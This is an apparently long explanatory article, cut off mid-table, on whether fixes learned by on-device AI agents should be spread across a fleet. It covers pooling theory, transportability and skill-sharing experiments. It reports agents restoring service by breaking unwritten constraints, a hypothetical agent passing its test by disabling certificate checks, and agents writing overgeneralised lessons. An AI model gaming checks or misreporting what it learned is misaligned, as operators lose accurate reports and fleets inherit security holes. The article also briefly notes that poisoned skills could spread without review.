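# Autonomous AI Agents on a Fleet of Different Devices: When Should a Local Adaptation Be Generalised?

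## A fix found on one device, and a fleet whose devices differ

AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out actions on a device with little or no step-by-step human direction. Some now run on the laptops, robots, vehicles and medical devices they act on, where they can find and fix a fault without waiting for a technician. The organisation responsible for the devices then has to decide whether to apply the fix to others. For example, a company might have 10,000 laptops, each with its own agent. On one laptop, the VPN, the encrypted connection to the company's network, stops working, and the agent repairs it. The company now has a fix that works on that laptop but may or may not be needed on the other 9,999.

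Those laptops form a fleet, meaning a set of devices that one organisation runs or one maker supplied. Some have an older version of the VPN program, some sit in a branch office with its own network equipment, some are Macs, and some belong to people who have changed settings by hand. Differences like these, in hardware, software versions, settings, users or surroundings, are called heterogeneity when they can change what a fix does. They make it hard to decide whether to generalise a fix, which means applying it to devices other than the one where the agent learned it. If all 10,000 laptops and their surroundings were identical, a fix that worked on one would very probably work on all, and generalising it would be a matter of logistics.

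### How the agent repairs one laptop

The VPN case comes from *What autonomous AI agents mean for Enterprise IT* (2026), a blog post by Nexthink, which makes software for managing employees' computers. Nexthink names an out-of-date configuration and a fault in DNS (the service that turns a server's name into a network address) as causes an agent might find. An invented but ordinary version of the repair combines both causes.

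1. The agent reads the VPN program's log and finds that the program cannot look up the address of the company's VPN server.
2. It asks the operating system which DNS server the program uses, sends that server a test query and gets no reply.
3. It infers that the configuration still lists a DNS server the company has retired, and writes a short script to replace the entry and restart the program.
4. It runs the script in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks actions outside a set range. The script fails, because the sandbox protects the configuration file.
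5. It reads the error message, rewrites the script to use a permitted command, runs it again and tests the connection. The VPN connects.

The final test shows only that the VPN connects, and the agent that wrote the fix also judges it. *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing server applications in which one agent proposes a fix and a separate "health judge" runs the tests. If the application is still unhealthy, the judge writes up what failed and a fresh repair agent starts from that summary. Even with this separation, the agents sometimes restored service by breaking an unwritten constraint, for example by relaxing a resource limit instead of dealing with a memory leak. The laptop agent could similarly restore the connection and pass the test by switching off the check on the VPN server's identity certificate. Copying that fix to the fleet would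 create the same security hole on 10,000 devices.

### What the repair leaves behind

An adaptation is any lasting change that an agent makes or learns from local experience. One VPN repair can leave several, including the changed setting, the script that changed it and possibly a note in the agent's memory. A person or the agent may also write up the procedure as a skill, a reusable set of instructions that a language-model agent loads when a task needs them. In systems that train on their own experience, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may change too. In a robot, those weights typically hold a policy, a learned mapping from what the robot observes to what it does.

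*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists four things an agent can change in itself: its model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its overall architecture. This scheme doesn't cover the VPN setting, because that is a change to the laptop and not to the agent. An organisation with a fleet has to care about both kinds of change, and practical distinctions are more useful to it than this scheme.

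| Adaptation | In the VPN case | Reading it | Testing it | Copying it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A new DNS entry | One line | Quick, on any laptop | Trivial, but the right value may differ by office | Easy if someone saved the old value |
| Script | Code that replaces the entry | Needs someone who knows the language | Runs on spare machines | Easy within one operating system | Deleting the script leaves its effects in place |
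| Skill | Instructions for diagnosing VPN failures | Plain language | Needs many trial runs, since an agent interprets the text | Easy | Deleting the file stops future use only |
| Memory | "VPN failures come from old DNS entries" | Readable, but one entry among many | Hard, since the effect depends on when the agent retrieves it | Easy, often without its context | Traces can survive in summaries |
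| Weights | A model trained on repair records | Not readable | Only through behaviour | Easy between identical models | Whole versions, not single lessons |

All five kinds of adaptation can be copied between devices easily enough, but that doesn't show how easy they are to read, test or undo. The kinds that are hardest to read and test are also the hardest to undo.

Even the setting at the top of the table is harder to undo than it seems. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three requirements for restoring a previous state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the change must already have the power to write it back, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the changed state. They also tested what happens when somebody edits a file after the agent has. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original contents but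 erased the later edit. A merge that compared the versions kept both sets of changes when they fell in separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead when they overlapped. Similarly, if an administrator adds a server address to the VPN configuration on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday removes it. The requirement about outside parties matters most for the certificate shortcut. Li and colleagues point out that switching off authentication even briefly can expose data, and switching it back on does not undo the exposure.

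*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's context as something one can always roll back, by cutting it off at an earlier point, and changes to the outside world as only partly reversible. That is right for an agent in the middle of a task, but not once the agent has stored a lesson and other records have absorbed it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes how deleting an entry from the main store can leave copies of it in summaries and indexes built from that entry. Removing a lesson from a model's weights is harder still, since nobody can delete one fact from them as one would delete a row from a table. An engineer can reinstall an earlier version of the model, but loses everything it has learned since. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving stored material and only 27 offer any way to roll it back.

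Agents' memories also tend to omit the circumstances that made a lesson true. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, reviewed lessons that agents wrote after failed tasks. In 19.5% to 35.1% of the updates, depending on the model and the task, the agent had dropped a lesson's conditions or stated it with unwarranted certainty. For instance, "Go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". An agent fixing a VPN could similarly turn "This laptop listed a retired DNS server" into "when the VPN fails, replace the DNS entry", a different claim that is often false.

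A partial remedy is to keep each lesson tied to the run that produced it. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, extract three types of advice from run records: strategies that worked, ways to recover from errors, and quicker routes to the same result. Each piece of advice keeps a link to its source, so an engineer can later check why it exists and whether the failures it addressed have stopped. The advice raised agents' scenario completion rate on unseen tasks by up to 14.3 percentage points. However, those tasks all came from one benchmark of simulated apps, and improving across tasks in a single environment is easier than improving across different laptops.

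### Three choices and two errors

The scope of an adaptation is the set of devices and conditions for which the organisation allows it, and promotion is the decision to widen that scope. The company can keep the VPN script on the one laptop, share it with laptops that meet stated conditions, or make the new DNS entry the default for the whole fleet.

Ordinary device-management software can already send a fix to many devices and apply it only where it is needed. Microsoft's *Remediations*, the documentation for a feature of its Intune management service, describes a package containing a detection script, a remediation script and metadata. The detection script runs first, and the remediation script runs only if the detection script exits with code 1, meaning it found the fault. Administrators choose which groups of devices get the package and which to exclude, and they can also run it manually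 on a single device.

The result then depends on what the detection script checks. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 laptops list the retired DNS server, and that 200 others, in a branch office, correctly use a local DNS server because no other server can find the office's printers and files. If the script checks for the retired server's address, the fix reaches the 300 and leaves the branch office alone. If it checks only whether the VPN connects, it works until the branch office's VPN fails for an unrelated reason. The fix then overwrites 200 correct settings without repairing the VPN. Checking for the symptom is much easier than checking for the cause, and an agent trying to restore one connection quickly doesn't need to distinguish between them.

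The decision can go wrong in two ways in this example. One error is to spread a fix that harms other devices. Making the new entry the fleet default repairs 300 laptops but damages 200. The damage is a case of negative transfer, a loss of performance caused by using in one setting something learned in another. The other error is to withhold a fix that would help. Keeping the fix on the first laptop damages nothing, but it leaves 299 people without a VPN until each of their agents works out the same answer.

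Withholding a fix can slow later repairs. When Li and colleagues gave their repair agents the post-mortems from an earlier run, the average time to resolve a failure fell by 38%. The earlier run used the same set of test failures, so the figure measures how much time an agent saves when a known fault recurs, which is the situation of the other 299 laptops. It is weak evidence about faults that only look alike.

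*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested whether a successful repair on one office task helps with a related one. An agent failed a task, received feedback and repaired its work until the result passed. An agent then tackled a related task with or without the record of that repair. In one set of 100 task pairs, the full record raised the number of successes from 42 to 67. In another set, the record did not help when the agent received it as text alone, with 45 tasks succeeding with it and 47 without. Procedures, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards, carried over well, but choices that suited only the first task sometimes overrode the new request. For example, one client asked for mid-year discounting in a valuation. The agent calculated it correctly, then delivered the full-year version because the user in the earlier task had approved that convention. A DNS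 address is a choice of this kind, while "check which DNS server the VPN program uses" is a procedure, so the company might reasonably promote the procedure to all 10,000 laptops and keep the address to 300.

Checking that a lesson is correct does not show whether it will help elsewhere, either. Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson that a human reviewer could not verify. In all five set-ups, the agents then did better on the tasks they had originally failed, but in four of the five they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. These agents learned only from failures, which is a harsher test than the VPN case, where the agent ends with a working repair. Agents that learned from successes improved more on new tasks.

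The two errors also differ in how easily the company can correct them. If it wrongly withheld a fix, it can send the fix out at any time. A bad fix has to be reversed on every laptop that received it, and Microsoft warns that a device that is offline may not receive a remediation command. A script that breaks a laptop's network connection can therefore prevent the correction from reaching it. This is the main reason engineers use a pilot group (the first devices to receive a change, which they watch before going further), a staged release (to successively larger groups, with a check between stages) and rollback (returning devices to their previous version).

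### Nexthink's prototype

Nexthink built a working version of most of this arrangement and described it in April 2026. The local part is a program of under 4 MB inside the software that the company already installs on employees' computers. A main agent receives each request and passes it to a more specialised one. An administrator sets each specialised agent's sandbox, tools, skills and language model, as well as the schedule or conditions that start it. On Windows the agents run PowerShell scripts in a restricted mode, while on Macs each command runs inside Apple's sandbox, so a script written for one system can't be used directly on the other.

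A safety layer around the agents checks new scripts before they run or go to an administrator for review, and it keeps the program that executes privileged scripts separate from the agent. One component searches a company-wide library for an approved script that solves the user's problem and, if it finds one, schedules the fix without asking an administrator. Scripts outside the library may face human review each time. The most important promotion decision is whether to admit a script to the library, because it can then reach any laptop whose problem appears to match.

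A central learning layer is meant to supply the library by collecting what happened in each incident, what the agent did, the outcome and any human verdict. In the VPN case, it would detect hundreds of similar failures on laptops with the same version of the VPN program, connect them with a recent policy change, and promote a validated script across the fleet. This layer is the least developed part. Nexthink reports early work on memory and reusable skills but gives no measurements of how well shared fixes perform. It says deeper research is needed on "which local fixes generalize", under what conditions they are safe, and how to govern them before reuse. The company promised a further post on the subject and has since published *Building Self-Improving IT Agents with Memory* on its blog.

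Nexthink, which sells software of this kind, launched an autonomous IT agent for employees called Spark in January 2026, and the press release's headline claimed that it resolves 77% of problems at first contact. Nexthink's argument that local agents need a central layer therefore also promotes its own product. Its admission that nobody yet knows how to sort the fixes is more credible because it runs against that interest. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their work on server applications, where the same symptom in a differently arranged system may need a different fix, and which lessons transfer safely "remains open".

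## Theory: when a lesson from one device holds on others

Statisticians have long studied a simpler form of this problem, in which several sources each have some data about their own circumstances. The choice is whether to draw conclusions about each source from its own data or from everyone's. Pooling the data reduces the effect of chance because there are more observations. But if the sources differ, pooling also pulls the result away from what is true of any one of them.

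A timeout shows this trade-off more simply than a repair script does. Suppose each laptop's agent sets how long the VPN program waits for the server before giving up, based on an estimate of the server's average response time on that laptop. Response times vary from one attempt to the next, and their average varies between laptops because some use slower networks. The agent can estimate the average from its own laptop's records or from the whole fleet's.

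### Noise against heterogeneity

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculated the exact expected error of both approaches. Their motivating case is a group of hospitals that each have too few patients to evaluate a procedure well, but the model applies to any quantity with an average. It has M devices with n observations each. The noise, μ, is the variance of observations around their device's true average, and the heterogeneity, σ², is the variance of those true averages across devices. The error of an estimate is its expected squared distance from the device's true average.

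A laptop that uses only its own records has an error of μ/n, because averaging n independent observations divides their variance by n. If M laptops pool their records, the error has two parts:

1. The noise part falls to μ/(Mn), since the average now covers Mn observations.
2. Heterogeneity adds a second part, because the pooled records estimate the mean of all M true averages, and the laptop itself contributes only 1/M of that mean. The gap between the laptop's true average and the mean is (M − 1)/M of its own average minus 1/M of each of the other M − 1. Squaring these weights and adding them gives an expected squared gap of σ²[(M − 1)² + (M − 1)]/M², which simplifies to σ²(M − 1)/M.

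The pooled error is therefore μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M. Subtracting it from the local error leaves (μ/n − σ²)(M − 1)/M, so pooling is better when the number of observations n is below μ/σ² and worse when it is above. The number of devices M affects the size of this difference but not which choice is better.

In Donahue and Kleinberg's worked case, μ is 10 and σ² is 1. For the timeout, single response times would typically differ from their laptop's average by about 3.2 seconds, and the laptops' averages would differ from the fleet's by about 1 second. The threshold is ten observations per laptop. With five observations on each of three laptops, the local error is 2.0 and the pooled error is 1.33. With 25 observations each, the local error falls to 0.4 and the pooled error to 0.8. At 25 observations each, adding laptops raises the pooled error, from 0.7 with two laptops to about 1.0 with 10,000.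 In a large fleet, the pooled error settles at σ², however much data the fleet collects.

A fix found on one laptop is a less reliable guide to another laptop than a fleet average is. On the same assumptions, copying one laptop's estimate to another gives an error of μ/n + 2σ², because both laptops differ independently from the fleet average. Even with unlimited observations of the first laptop, the error is 2.0, twice that of the fleet average. A laptop's own estimate from five response times has the same error, so copying helps only laptops with fewer than five.

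Real devices also have different numbers of observations. Donahue and Kleinberg consider two devices with five observations each and a third with 25. The first two each have an error of 2 alone, 1.5 if they pool with each other, and 1.55 if the third joins them, because its 25 observations dominate the average. Joining them also raises the third device's error, from 0.40 to 0.41. The best arrangement therefore pools the first two and leaves the third alone. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, proved that a simple procedure always finds the grouping with the lowest total error, where each device's error is weighted by its number of observations. The procedure adds devices to one group, starting with those that have the fewest observations, and stops when the next device would do worse by joining. Keeping everything local and pooling everything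 can each produce a total error that is larger than this grouping's by any factor.

The same pattern appears outside the simple model. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026) simulates shops that learn what customers choose from each other's records as well as their own. Pooling the records reduces the noise in each shop's estimate when the shops are alike, but makes the estimate systematically wrong for individual shops when they differ a lot. Borrowing also loses its value as each shop's own history grows, which the simulations trace from 30 to 500 observations.

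### Partial pooling

An agent can combine its own records with the fleet's by giving its own average a weight w and the fleet average a weight 1 − w. If the company knows the fleet average, as it very nearly would with 10,000 laptops, the error is w²μ/n + (1 − w)²σ². The best weight is w = n/(n + μ/σ²), which reduces the error to μσ²/(μ + nσ²).

With this weight, the fleet average counts as μ/σ² extra observations from the laptop itself, or ten in the worked case. A new laptop with no records uses the fleet's value. Its own records get a third of the weight after five observations and five-sevenths after 25.

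| Observations per laptop | Own records only | Three laptops pooled | Partial pooling, three laptops | Partial pooling, fleet average known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, even with only three laptops. It helps most at ten observations, where the local and pooled estimates have the same error and mixing them halves it. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for estimating averages. If the local estimate is noisy, giving some positive weight to the shared model always lowers the expected squared error.

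An older form of this idea is the James–Stein estimator, which Donahue and Kleinberg discuss as a relative of their method. It takes one noisy measurement from each of several sources and shrinks them all by a factor calculated from the measurements. With three or more sources, the total expected error is lower than that of the raw measurements, even if the measured quantities are unrelated.

A company can combine fleet and local evidence in this way to estimate how often a fix works, although it can't combine two DNS addresses. Suppose that a fix succeeds on 90% of laptops across the fleet, that the fleet's record again counts as ten local trials, and that a branch office has tried the fix five times with one success. The estimate for the branch office is (9 + 1)/15, or 67%. If the office reaches five successes in 25 trials, the estimate falls to (9 + 5)/35, or 40%. The fleet's good record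 slows the estimate's fall towards the office's own success rate of 20% but doesn't prevent it.

### The threshold theorem

A timeout is a single number, but an agent may learn a model with thousands of parameters. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to a broad class of models. In federated learning, devices train a shared model by sending updates, but not their raw data, to a central server. The paper compares purely local training with FedAvg, the standard method, which averages the devices' updates into one model for all of them.

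Heterogeneity can be measured as R², the average squared distance between each device's best model and the mean of those models. With m devices and N observations in all, the error of a shared model is of order 1/N + R², and that of local training is of order m/N. It has been proved that no method can guarantee a better order of error than the smaller of these two. Up to a constant factor, one shared model is therefore optimal when R² is below the order of m/N, and local training is optimal when R² is above it. If every device has n observations, m/N equals 1/n, so the rule matches the one for averages, where pooling wins when σ²/μ is below 1/n.

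The theorem is compatible with partial pooling because it holds only up to a constant factor. In the timeout example, when the company knows the fleet average, the best mixture can at most halve the error of the better extreme. If constant factors are ignored, errors of 0.5 and 1.0 count as equally good, but a company may well care about the difference. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two basic methods are sufficient in practice, and in the published version they call the result an "approximate alternative". Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, add that a shared model followed by fine-tuning on each device is also optimal up to a constant factor, under extra conditions.

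The theorem also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing R. The company can train both a shared model and local models, measure both on fresh cases, and use whichever makes fewer errors. This works when somebody can check the answers, for instance by seeing whether the VPN connects. Otherwise the company has to estimate the heterogeneity directly, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

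### A good average can hide harm

Every error in the table is an average over both typical and unusual devices. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that a device whose true value is far from the rest may do much worse than its expected error, and in their model no device has information about whether its value is far from the rest. Chen and colleagues also distinguish average error from the error on a single device, in their case for trained models. If a company knows only the fleet's average error, and all its devices have equally long records, one device among 10,000 could in principle have an error 10,000 times the average.

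In the timeout example, partial pooling gives a laptop a worse estimate than its own records would when the squared distance between its true average and the fleet average is more than 2σ² + μ/n. With five observations per laptop, this means a distance of more than 2 seconds. If the true averages follow a bell curve, about 5% of laptops are that far out. With 25 observations, the limit drops to about 1.5 seconds, and about 12% of laptops are beyond it. So the change from 0.40 to 0.29 in the table's last row is an improvement on average, but it makes the estimate worse on about 1,200 of 10,000 laptops.

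Partial pooling can greatly increase the error for an individual laptop. A laptop that is 3 seconds from the fleet average and has five observations would have an error of 4.2 with partial pooling and 2.0 without it. Chen and colleagues' theorem holds for each device separately only if every device's best model lies within R of the average, which excludes exactly the devices at risk.

Differences between devices in a real fleet usually don't follow a neat bell curve. The 200 laptops in the branch office with its own DNS server are 2% of the fleet, so a fix that fails on all of them can still work on the other 98%. But those failures are all in one office and share a cause that the company could look up.

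### Collaborating without knowing who is similar

*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) presents a method that lets agents benefit from similar devices without knowing in advance how similar they are. Each agent computes a noisy correction to its model from an observation, subtracts the correction that the same observation would give under the fleet's shared objective, and adds the fleet's average correction. If the agent resembles the others, most of the noise cancels. For linear problems, Zhang and Azizan proved that this multiplies the error of learning alone by the larger of 1/M and δ, where M is the number of agents and δ runs from 0 for identical agents to 1 for very different ones. With 10,000 agents, each would need roughly a twentieth of the data it would need alone if δ were 0.05, and about the same amount as alone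 if δ were 1.

Labbi, Mangold and Moulines (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA*, object that methods of this kind require the ratios between different agents' data distributions, which nobody has in practice. (Zhang and Azizan propose estimating them during learning.) Labbi et al. use a simpler method, in which each device adjusts its model by a fixed mixture of its own correction and the fleet's average correction. As long as its own correction has any weight, the device can settle only on its own right answer, because once the models stop changing, the average correction must be zero, and so each device's own correction must be zero too.

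The mixed method quickly reduces the part of the error that devices share, but the part in which they differ shrinks more slowly the less weight each device gives to its own corrections. Labbi and colleagues set that weight to one over the number of devices, so the time needed to learn the differences grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. In their simulations with ten agents, the mixed method reached each agent's own solution faster than learning alone, while the fully pooled method got stuck at an error several orders of magnitude higher when the agents' goals differed strongly. With 10,000 laptops, though, a branch office could spend a long time close to the fleet's value before reaching its own. The guarantee covers only where learning ends up, so a device could still do harm along the way.

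How widely a lesson should spread also depends on how exact it must be. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) simulates 20 clients that collaborate only while doing so helps them reach a target accuracy. When the clients differed strongly, they had no useful collaborators left as soon as the target became stricter. When they differed little, working with everyone remained worthwhile except at very high accuracy. This fits the earlier contrast between the VPN procedure, a loose lesson that holds almost everywhere, and the exact DNS address.

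There is also a limit to what a method can discover from the data alone, even when all the sources share the same best rule for classifying cases. Suppose some sources are informative and many are noisy. Someone who knew which were which could pool the good ones and learn quickly. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that no method working only from the data can always learn as quickly when each source has few observations. Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that this remains impossible however many observations each source has.

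Hanneke and Xu's result doesn't contradict the more optimistic ones. Zhang and Azizan, like Labbi and colleagues, compare their methods with learning alone, whereas Hanneke and Xu compare theirs with the best possible choice of partners, a much higher standard. Their proof also needs the number of sources to grow exponentially with the observations per source. A fleet of 10,000 laptops with a few dozen observations each probably doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem gives such a company reason for caution but doesn't prove that it faces the same limit.

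Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that a ranking of the sources by how close they are to the target is enough to pool them almost optimally, which is more useful to a company than the impossibility result. The best pool may leave some sources out and may differ from one target to the next, because one source can be informative about another without the reverse being true. A company already has rough information of this kind in its inventory, which lists each laptop's office, operating system and VPN version. It still needs to know which of these differences affect the fix.

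### Which differences matter

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result from one population holds in another. They call this transportability. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

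P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

Here do(x) means someone applied the treatment x instead of just observing it, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York.

The same formula works for a fleet. Suppose that a fix succeeds on 95% of laptops with version A of the VPN client and on 40% of those with version B. If 80% of the pilot group runs version A, the pilot's success rate would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%. But if only 30% of the whole fleet runs version A, the fleet's rate would be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40%, or 56.5%. On 10,000 laptops, the expected number of failures would be 1,600 at the pilot's rate and 4,350 at the fleet's.

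To find this out, the company only needed a pilot that included both versions, with separate results recorded for each. The pilot didn't have to resemble the fleet. The company can also make a better decision with the separate results than with either average. Of the 4,350 failures, 4,200 would be on version B, so limiting the fix to version A would give 2,850 repairs and 150 failures.

All of this rests on the assumption that the success rate for each version is the same in the pilot as in the fleet. To make such assumptions visible, Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram. An analyst draws the causes of the outcome with arrows between them, then adds a marker pointing to every part that might work differently in the two populations. A missing marker is a claim that this part works the same way in both. For the VPN fix, the position of the marker has different consequences:

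- If it points only to the client version, the fleet has a different mix of versions and the company can reweight the results.
- If it points only to which laptops receive the fix, the company can ignore it, provided the pilot assigned the fix at random. A pilot in which agents chose where to try the fix doesn't have this protection.
- If it points to the outcome itself, something unmeasured changes how well the fix works, and the company needs data from the fleet.

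*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes any such diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists.

Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can be badly misleading. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is related to age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. New Yorkers might differ in skill because they are older or because they learn languages at a different age. Each explanation calls for a different formula, and data on skill alone can't show which explanation is right.

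An analyst who reweighted the VPN results by laptop model would have the same problem. Suppose that in the pilot 90% of new models and 10% of old models run version A. The fix then works on 89.5% of new models and 45.5% of old ones. If half the fleet consists of new models, reweighting predicts a success rate of 67.5%. But if the administrators have held back an update, so that only half of the fleet's new models run version A, the true rate is again 56.5%. The prediction is wrong because laptop model was only a proxy for client version, and the relationship between the two differed between the pilot and the fleet.

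Events that happen after the fix need a different adjustment. For instance, the fix might work only once the user restarts the laptop. If pilot users restart promptly and other employees don't, the company has to weight the pilot results by how often the other employees restart after receiving the fix, not by how often they restarted before it.

When the pilot contains no version B laptops, the formula lacks version B's success rate, and reweighting can't supply it. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the fleet's rate could be anything from 28.5% to 98.5%. A larger pilot of version A laptops wouldn't narrow this range. Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, such as that a cause adds the same amount to the effect in every group, can justify further conclusions. With a short script, an engineer may be able to justify such an assumption by checking that both versions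 read the same configuration file in the same way, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable to read. Without a justified assumption, somebody has to try the fix on version B, and how many laptops that takes is a question of staged-release design.

### How well the theory fits a repair

A repair script run twice on the same laptop with the same fault will usually do the same thing both times, so μ is close to zero and the agent can learn nearly everything about how the script works on that laptop from one trial. With so little noise, pooling can't help much by reducing it. Sharing a script saves the work of finding it, as with Li and colleagues' repair agents, but the pooling models leave this saving out. Transportability is therefore the better guide for scripts and settings. The pooling results fit adaptations that agents build up from many noisy observations, such as timeouts, remembered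 success rates and model weights. They fit large neural networks only loosely, because Chen and colleagues assume a simpler class of models and the two recent methods apply to linear problems.

A company rarely knows σ² either. It can estimate σ² once many laptops have tried the same fix, since the variance of the laptops' own averages should be about σ² + μ/n. If averages of 25 observations have a variance of 1.4 and noise accounts for 0.4, σ² is about 1. But a new fix has run on only one laptop, which gives no information about how laptops differ, and running it there a thousand more times would reduce only the noise. Reusing σ² from an earlier fix isn't safe, because laptops that behave identically when a script changes a timeout may behave quite differently when it changes a DNS server. Experiments with agents that share written skills have measured how often sharing does harm.

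The theory also uses squared error, which suits few repairs because, as Donahue and Kleinberg acknowledge, it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. A timeout that is too long wastes a few seconds, but one that is too short can stop the VPN from connecting. For a fix that either works or does damage, a company can directly compare the harm from a failure with the benefit of a success. If the fix works with probability p, it is worth applying when the harm is less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit. This limit is 19 for version A and about 0.67 for version B.

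Suppose a successful repair saves ten minutes and a failed one wastes an hour, six times as much. The company should then send the fix to version A but not to version B. If it used only the fleet's average success rate of 56.5%, it would calculate a limit of 1.3, which is below six, and withhold the fix from every laptop, including the 3,000 on which it nearly always works.

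## Experiments with language-model agents that share written skills

Any agent that can read can use a written skill, so skills are an obvious thing for a fleet to share. Several research groups have built systems that gather lessons from many agents, turn them into skills or memories, and give them to agents that never had the original experience. Their experiments measure how much the lessons help, and some also measure how often they do harm.

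### SkillClaw's nightly loop

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system from Alibaba that updates a shared pool of skills every night. It works with OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that uses software tools to carry out its user's requests. One round runs as follows:

1. During the day, each agent records its sessions in full, including every action and every error message. The final answer alone would hide most faults, such as a wrongly formatted argument or a missing check.
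2. A central server groups the sessions by the skills that the agents used. Sessions without a skill go into a separate group.
3. A language model reads the successes and failures in each group together. It can edit the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It is supposed to keep the steps that successful sessions support and change only those behind the failures.
4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, using idle user environments, and a model compares the outcomes.
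5. If the new version does better, every agent receives it the next morning. If not, the server files it away unused.

No person approves an edit at any stage, so a malicious instruction that passed the test would spread like any other edit. Every skill applies to the whole fleet, limited only by a short description that each agent reads when deciding whether to load the skill.

Ma and colleagues call grouping sessions by skill a "natural ablation", but an ablation removes one part of a system and holds the rest constant. This grouping holds the skill constant while the users, tasks and machines all vary. If a skill works for one user and fails for another, the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. SkillClaw's summary of each session lists the skills used, any tool errors and a rough quality score. It omits the operating system and software versions, which a fleet's administrator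 would probably check first, although the full record may mention them.

### Can the pool get worse?

Ma and colleagues tested the loop with eight simulated users over six days. The users' tasks came from WildClawBench, a collection of 60 tasks in six categories, and ran in Linux containers (isolated environments that each act like a separate computer). One model, Qwen3-Max, carried out the tasks, edited the skills and judged the edits. The paper gives results for four of the six categories, and scores rose in all four.

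| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain after a night with an accepted edit | Gain after a night with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 7.27 | 4.55 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 0 | 8.00 |

The last column is odd because an unedited pool shouldn't improve. On the third night, the system had no new search skill to test, so it retested the existing pool and recorded the higher score as the new best, which raised the search score from 30.00% to 34.55%. In the safety category, three nights of accepted edits left the score at 24%, and a retest of the unchanged pool then raised it to 32%. Three more retests of an unchanged pool, all in the social category, did not beat the earlier score. WildClawBench has an average of ten tasks per category, so 4.55 points is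 less than half a task and 8 points is less than one.

The nightly test gave the same pool different readings on different nights, so it is noisy and can pass a worse skill. This undermines Ma and colleagues' argument that the pool "does not degrade over time" because only improvements enter it. The daytime scores might not reveal a decline. They stay the same to two decimal places for up to five days, which suggests that they are the best readings so far carried forward, and those can't fall even if the skills get worse.

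Suppose a pool's true score is 30%, and readings follow a bell curve around it with a typical error of 3 points. The highest of five readings will average about 33.5%, even though nothing has improved. With the same error, an edit that lowers the true score by 2 points would still score higher than the old version in about a third of single comparisons. SkillClaw's rule doesn't require repeated comparisons or a minimum gain, either of which would prevent many of these mistakes.

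The test stopped most edits. According to the paper's nightly lists, the system tested new text on 19 occasions across the four categories and accepted it on six. The only accepted search edit was an instruction for agents to confirm that a file exists before reading it, which is sensible advice on almost any machine.

Other edits would be riskier on a mixed fleet. The editing model's instructions are to fill skills with facts about the environment, such as file formats and the network ports that services use, and to leave out general good practice. In a separate test on three custom requests, one round of editing raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The largest gain was on saving a report, where the score rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill included details such as where the file belonged. Like the address of a DNS server, these facts can differ from one device to another. They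 were safe to share in the experiment because every container was set up in much the same way.

The editing model may also replace such a fact when several sessions fail with the old value and succeed with a new one. In the VPN example, the 200 laptops in the branch office would produce this evidence if the shared skill listed the main office's DNS server. The model could conclude that the address had changed for everyone. The nightly test would reveal the mistake only if it ran on laptops outside the branch office, and a laptop that its owner shuts down every evening can't run it.

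### Skills learned from one task or several

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark that tests whether skills work outside the setting that produced them. It has 382 office tasks for six technical job roles, including data scientist and project manager, and 22 skills, such as handling PDF files or writing database queries. Automated tests grade each result.

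The researchers had five systems try to improve handwritten skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, using experience from either one task or five. They then measured the percentage-point change in the share of tests passed on new tasks.

| System | Skill improved on one task | Skill improved on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | −1.4 | +18.0 |
| Codex | +0.4 | +8.3 |
| Memento | +0.1 | +2.0 |
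| MemP | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | −2.7 | −3.9 |

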